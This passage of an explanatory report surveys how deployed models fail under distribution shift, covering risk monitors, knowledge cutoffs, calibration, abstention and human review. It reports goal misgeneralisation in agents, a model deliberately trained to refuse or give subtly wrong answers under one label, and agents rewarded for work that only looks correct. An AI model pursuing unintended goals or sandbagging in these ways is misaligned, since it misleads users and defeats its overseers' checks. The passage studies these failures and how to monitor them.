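Even a few true labels can replace some of these assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, argue that monitors without any labels can guarantee a low false-alarm rate only by assuming things about the model's calibration that are hard to check. Their method uses a small set of labelled cases at every step and a larger set of unlabelled ones. A second model supplies synthetic labels for both sets. The estimated error rate is

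R̂ = ηA + B − ηC,

where A is the error rate on the unlabelled cases according to the synthetic labels, B is the true error rate on the labelled cases, and C is the error rate on the labelled cases according to the synthetic labels. The number η sets how far to rely on the synthetic labels.

For example, suppose A is 20 per cent, B is 30 per cent and C is 22 per cent. The synthetic labels understate the error on the labelled cases by 8 points, so with η = 1 the method adds 8 points to A and estimates 28 per cent. The labelled cases correct the bias in the synthetic labels, so the estimate is right on average however bad those labels are. Good synthetic labels make the estimate less noisy. If the synthetic labels are uninformative, the method lowers η towards zero and relies on the true labels.

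The monitor averages these estimates over all steps since deployment and computes a lower confidence bound on the average. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance that the operator chooses. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The true average error passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm.

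In a second test, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200. The average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. When different models supplied the synthetic labels, the average time to an alarm ranged from 509 steps with the weakest model to 450 with GPT-4.1. The synthetic labels brought the alarm forward, but most of the delay remained. These tests allowed a fairly high chance of a false alarm, 25 per cent in most cases.

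Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment. If a model's error rate was 10 per cent for the first 1,000 steps and 30 per cent after that, its average error would take 333 steps after the change to reach 15 per cent, even with perfect measurements. The method therefore suits lasting deterioration better than sudden failures.

The guarantee on false alarms holds for any sequence of shifts and any quality of synthetic labels, provided that the loss has known limits, η depends only on earlier data, and every step has at least one true label. The labelled cases must also come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, which is often the hardest condition to meet. For example, a clinic may confirm a diagnosis only when its model has flagged the patient. To meet the condition, the clinic would have to give a full check to some patients chosen at random,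 whether or not the model flagged them.

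## Language models and agents on unfamiliar inputs

Most of the monitors described so far compare new data with a sample of the training data. The user of a commercial language model usually has no such sample, because companies train these models on much of the public web and often don't disclose which texts they used.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Even a full list of a language model's training texts would not settle whether an input is unfamiliar. Almost any long question is new word for word, but its subject and the reasoning it needs may be common in the training data. Familiarity can also differ between stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. In post-training, the developer uses far fewer examples to train it to follow instructions and solve chosen tasks. An input can be common in pretraining and absent from post-training.

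A model may also fail to recall what its training data contained. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models check whether citations are genuine, using papers from 2024 and 2025. Qwen3-235B had one of the latest training cutoffs, June 2025, but was still among the models that most often flagged genuine citations as fake. *HALLMARK* concludes that the gap between seeing a text in training and reliably recalling it matters as much as the cutoff. Anthropic publishes separate cutoff dates for its models' training data and for their reliable knowledge.

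This section covers four separate cases. The last involves an agent, a system in which a model chooses an action, such as running a program, and receives its result before choosing the next.

| Case | Example | What the training data lack |
|---|---|---|
| Newer facts | Who runs a company that replaced its chief executive last month | The current answer |
| Rare languages or domains | Local land law in a language with few websites | Enough examples |
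| New combinations | A tax calculation explained in rhyme | The combination, though each skill is common |
| Changed environments | An agent that learned one booking system and now has to use another | The effects of its actions |

When a fact changes after training, the correct answer to the same question can change, which is a concept shift. The other cases mostly change the inputs, though a change in the environment can also change which action is right.

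### Facts newer than the training data

*LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models on events that nobody could have predicted, such as George Foreman's death on 21 March 2025. A model with older data might reply that Foreman is still alive, which is a silent failure, or it might decline to answer. For events after each model's knowledge ended, refusal rates ranged from 13 per cent for Gemma 3 4B to 99 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *LLMLagBench* attributes the difference to post-training. A model with an old cutoff can therefore avoid silent failures if its developer has trained it to decline such questions.

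Accuracy does not always fall after the training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight models on research papers published over 26 months. Accuracy did not decline after the cutoff on questions written by a language model, but it did on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. A plausible reason is that filling in a blank requires recalling a particular text, while a generated question may contain enough information to work out the answer.

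In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), two older models checked claims made after their training cutoffs more accurately than earlier claims. GPT-3.5 was right on 80 per cent of the later claims and 66 per cent of the earlier ones, and GPT-4o on 80 and 73 per cent. But a claim made after the cutoff can concern an earlier event, so a claim's date is a poor guide to whether it is new to the model.

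The most dangerous period for a user is when a model lacks knowledge but still claims to have it. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) measures this period by dating the end of the model's knowledge and the end of its claims. Knowledge ends with the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance. Claims end with the last quarter in which the model claims to know the answer at least about half as often as it did for 2015–2020. For example, if accuracy for 2015–2020 was 90 per cent and chance is 50 per cent, the midpoint is 70 per cent. If accuracy stays above that level until March and the claims continue until September, a user should distrust the model's claims about the six months between. Retrieval from up-to-date documents, described earlier, can supply the missing facts.

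### Rare languages, new domains and new combinations

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) translated benchmark questions into Marathi and compared the models' confidence before and after. GPT-5.4's calibration hardly changed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's got somewhat worse on factual recall. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about languages with little written text, or about facts recorded only in such a language, because Marathi has more than 80 million speakers and a translated question still asks about the same fact.

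Language models can do much worse in unfamiliar domains. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small language models that choose from a list of options, as a system for routing customer messages might. On four ordinary tasks, Qwen3-0.6B was right 73 per cent of the time and Qwen3-4B 91 per cent. On Banking77, where the model must pick a bank customer's intention from 77 options, they scored 18 and 55 per cent. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.18 to 0.47 for the smaller model and from 0.08 to 0.40 for the larger. The long list of options also makes the task harder, so unfamiliarity does not explain the whole decline. Banking77 is also public, and Qwen3's pretraining data may well include it.

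Changing how familiar parts are combined can also cause errors. When the researchers added an option that nearly duplicated an existing one, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy was 59 per cent, compared with 73 per cent on the ordinary tasks. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about one percentage point, which is within chance variation for a test of 204 questions. Adding a similar option is a mild change, and it does not test whether a model can combine two skills it has always used separately.

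### Confidence on harder questions

In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Average confidence was 88 per cent, while accuracy was 79 per cent. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

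The researchers built one of the sets, LifeEval, to vary difficulty and nothing else. The model receives a person's sex and the age they have already reached. It guesses the age k at which the person will die and gives the probability that the guess is within r years. American life tables give the true probability,

p = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the chance of living to age i, given the age already reached, and qᵢ is the chance of then dying at that age. With r = 20, average confidence was 80.5 per cent and the true probability 92.0. With r = 1, confidence was 34.2 per cent and the true probability only 9.6. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but not nearly enough.

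The five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps at length before answering, averaged an ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval. The other six averaged 0.150, although their guesses were almost as good. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because several of those six are older or smaller.

A question can be hard without being unfamiliar. In LifeEval, changing r from 20 to 1 makes success unlikely even for an actuary, but the models may have seen the life tables in training. The name of a new chief executive is easy to state, but a model can't know it from old data. LifeEval is arguably the more favourable case for calibration, because the question itself shows how hard it is, while nothing in a question about a company reveals that its chief executive has changed.

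### Post-training and a model's own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open-weight models before and after post-training. It uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and takes confidence from the probabilities that each model gave to the four options. The table averages the results over the six models.

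| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| After post-training, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| After post-training, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training made the models more accurate but much less well calibrated, and the chat format added a little to both effects. All six models followed this pattern, though the rise in ECE ranged from 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B.

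The researchers then placed an answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked, when the same answer appeared in the model's turn. Presenting the model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence.

The benefit may be smaller in practice than in this test. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The answers a model chooses are mostly right. MMLU also involves no deliberate shift, so the study measures the models' baseline overconfidence, not how their confidence changes on unfamiliar questions.

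### Does training in calibration transfer?

Post-training can also improve calibration if the developer rewards it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Their models state a confidence p₁ before reasoning and p₂ after answering. The reward for each attempt is

R = c + f + [1 − (p₁ − s)²] + [1 − (p₂ − c)²],

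where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, f is 1 if the response has the required format, and s is the share of attempts at the same question that were right. Squared penalties favour honest probabilities. If an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24, while 0.9 has one of 0.33.

The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems. They then tested the models, without further training, on GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The table compares the larger model's final confidence with that of a model rewarded only for correct answers.

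| Test | CALIBER's accuracy | ECE, rewarded for answers alone | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.7% | 0.162 | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 58.0% | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

Calibration transferred almost fully to GPQA and partly to TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, the ordinary model was about 99 per cent confident but got only 5 per cent of answers right. CALIBER lowered its confidence to about 45 per cent, which is much better but still far too high. CALIBER also reduced accuracy on mathematics by 1.6 percentage points.

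On GPQA, the smaller model's ECE fell from 0.609 to 0.093, but its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was only 0.585. As with Model C in the earlier comparison of three classifiers, its average confidence was roughly right, but its confidence in individual answers was little help in deciding which ones to trust.

These tests differ from the mathematics problems, but the model may have seen similar material in pretraining. They show that a model can apply a habit of caution to other subjects, but not that it would become cautious about a fact that changed after its training.

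### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also fail through goal misgeneralisation, in which it keeps its skills after a shift but uses them to pursue a goal that its developer did not intend. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Langosco and colleagues with demonstrating this in 2022.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then placed the coin at random locations. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end.

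In another game, agents collected keys to open chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was always useful. When levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agents still collected all the keys, though half of them were useless. *Institutional AI* also describes an early example with Gopher, a language model that learned to ask for the values of unknown variables before evaluating an expression. It still asked a question when the expression had no unknowns.

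The cause is an ambiguity in the training data. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward on every training level, so the agent cannot learn from the reward which one the developer wants. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that fits two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. Such an agent resembles the underspecified tumour classifiers described earlier, except that it is still skilled after the shift.

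Researchers can distinguish goal misgeneralisation from simple incompetence by measuring an agent's success at the suspected goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) counts the keys its agents carry on levels with at most three reachable chests. An agent has no use for more than three keys on these levels, so a high count suggests that it is pursuing keys for their own sake.

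When only the coin's position has changed, a detector for unfamiliar inputs may miss the change because the walls, obstacles and coin all look as they did in training. The network may have no feature that records the coin's position if it could succeed in training without one. A detector sensitive enough to register the change might also flag a harmless new background colour. The agent's confidence can also fail to reveal the problem, because its probability for moving right reflects how well that action worked in training, and the path to the right is still clear.

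### A language model built to fail

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a language model with a similar fault. They made two copies of each of 375 multiple-choice questions, labelling one "Distribution: A" and the other "Distribution: B". They then trained Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob, in equal measure. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse.

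Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then rewarded only right answers. Alice earns rewards on these questions and Bob doesn't, so training made the model respond as Alice almost every time. Accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40 to 63 per cent. On identical questions labelled B, accuracy fell from 40 per cent to zero because Alice refuses to answer them, although the model was still able to.

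In a variation, the unhelpful character didn't refuse but gave the letter after the right one, such as C when the answer was B. Training on one label again ruined performance on the other, but these failures were harder to spot than refusals because they looked like ordinary answers.

The researchers also labelled tasks with the years 2024 to 2027. After training on 2025 tasks, the model still performed badly on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027. Regular retraining could therefore appear to work each year without improving performance on the next year's tasks.

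The researchers built the model to fail, so the experiment does not show how often such failures arise naturally. It also tested question answering, not an agent acting in a changed environment. But it does show that performance can improve on the training tasks while collapsing completely on equally easy ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the same problem could arise more naturally if post-training rewards an agent for work that looks correct. Over a long task, a small difference between what was rewarded and the intended goal can affect many later actions.

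### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The paper comes largely from Anthropic's research programme and appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference. It puts the same task to a model at least 30 times and splits the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

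Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer.

The main results use a version for probabilities, but squared error is easier to follow and gave similar results. Suppose there are four options and the right answer is A.

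| Answers given | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A 40%, and B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.6 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty explains only part of this, because longer attempts at the same question were less consistent than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, a trend the researchers call noisy.

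From this, the paper predicts that advanced systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but rejects the conclusion. Computing bias requires known right answers, which open-ended work seldom provides. Kinne is most concerned about a model whose answers stay consistent while gradually becoming less accurate, and argues that the method cannot detect this.

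If the correct answers were kept up to date, such a drift would appear as rising bias, so the problem comes more from the missing answers than from the formula. It is still a serious limit, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that their training and test goals were well specified, and expect consistent errors to dominate where goals are poorly specified.

The last two rows of the table also show that error-incoherence can be the same whether the errors are scattered or always B. An agent that pursued the same wrong goal in two attempts out of five would count as mostly incoherent. High variance therefore doesn't prove that a model's failures lack a common direction.

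The experiments also test hard tasks rather than unfamiliar ones. A model asked to name a company's new chief executive may give the old one's name every time, which makes its error entirely bias, and the CoinRun agents also failed consistently.

### Testing

A test for goal misgeneralisation has to separate features that always occurred together in training, as moving the coin did, so someone has to think of those features first. Ten features, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations, and a developer will probably test only a few. Tests of recent knowledge need a steady supply of new questions, and the results in *Test of Time* suggest writing them in more than one form.

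Asking each question repeatedly shows whether errors are erratic, but it takes many times the computation. Averaging the answers also reduces variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to 1/E, but bias stayed the same. If bias² is 0.32 and variance is 0.48, averaging eight answers cuts their sum from 0.80 to 0.38, and more answers cannot bring it below 0.32.

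### Abstention

Saeed and colleagues measured the drawbacks of letting a model decline to answer. They set a target error rate of at most 10 per cent on answered cases and tested each rule for declining on nine shifted datasets with three training runs, for a total of 27 tests per model. The learned score combines several measures, including the highest probability, its lead over the next-highest and the number of options.

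| Rule for answering | Qwen3-0.6B: answered / wrong / targets missed | Qwen3-4B: answered / wrong / targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability above a threshold | 43% / 16.0% / 15 of 27 | 56% / 7.7% / 5 of 27 |
| Learned score below a threshold | 38% / 6.4% / 5 of 27 | 56% / 4.8% / 3 of 27 |
| Conformal set contains one option | 54% / 24.5% / 14 of 27 | 74% / 12.1% / 9 of 27 |

The learned score kept errors lowest, but it left 62 per cent of cases to someone else with the smaller model and 44 per cent with the larger. It also needed labelled examples to set the threshold and still missed the target in some tests. On Banking77 and a set of financial news, Qwen3-0.6B was wrong 30 to 60 per cent of the time even in the 5 per cent of cases where it was most confident, so no confidence threshold could have helped much. Distance from familiar inputs predicted errors little better than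 chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50.

An easier measure is to let the model choose "none of the above". With that option, both models lost only 4 to 5 points on a test where half the requests fitted none of the other options. When the researchers removed the right answer and did not offer "none of the above", the learned score led the smaller model to decline only 36 per cent of cases and the larger 17 per cent. Their answers in the remaining cases were all wrong.

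Agreement between repeated answers is another possible signal of correctness. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) trains a confidence score to predict how often a model would repeat its answer. The method needs no labels, and once the score is trained, it needs only one answer per question. The guarantee covers agreement, and the remaining error depends on how closely agreement tracks correctness. For example, if a model is asked for a company's current chief executive and names the former one every time, its answers agree perfectly but are all wrong.

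### Human review

Reviewers who saw only low-confidence answers would miss many invented ones. In *Beyond Calibration*, invented answers had an average confidence of 0.84 before reasoning and 0.76 after, higher than for other kinds of error.

Operators therefore also need to check some cases at random. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of an error that occurs in 1 per cent of cases, they must check 299 cases, or 2,995 if the error occurs in one case in a thousand. The reviewer also has to be able to recognise the error. Someone who watched the CoinRun agent only on levels with the coin at the end would see it only succeed.

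Checking an agent's work after it finishes is too late if it has done something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging repeated attempts is also impractical for such actions, because the world cannot be reset between attempts. A person can approve each action beforehand, but if an agent proposes 200 a day and each takes three minutes to check, the checking takes ten hours. Process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning, might do some of this checking. However, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.
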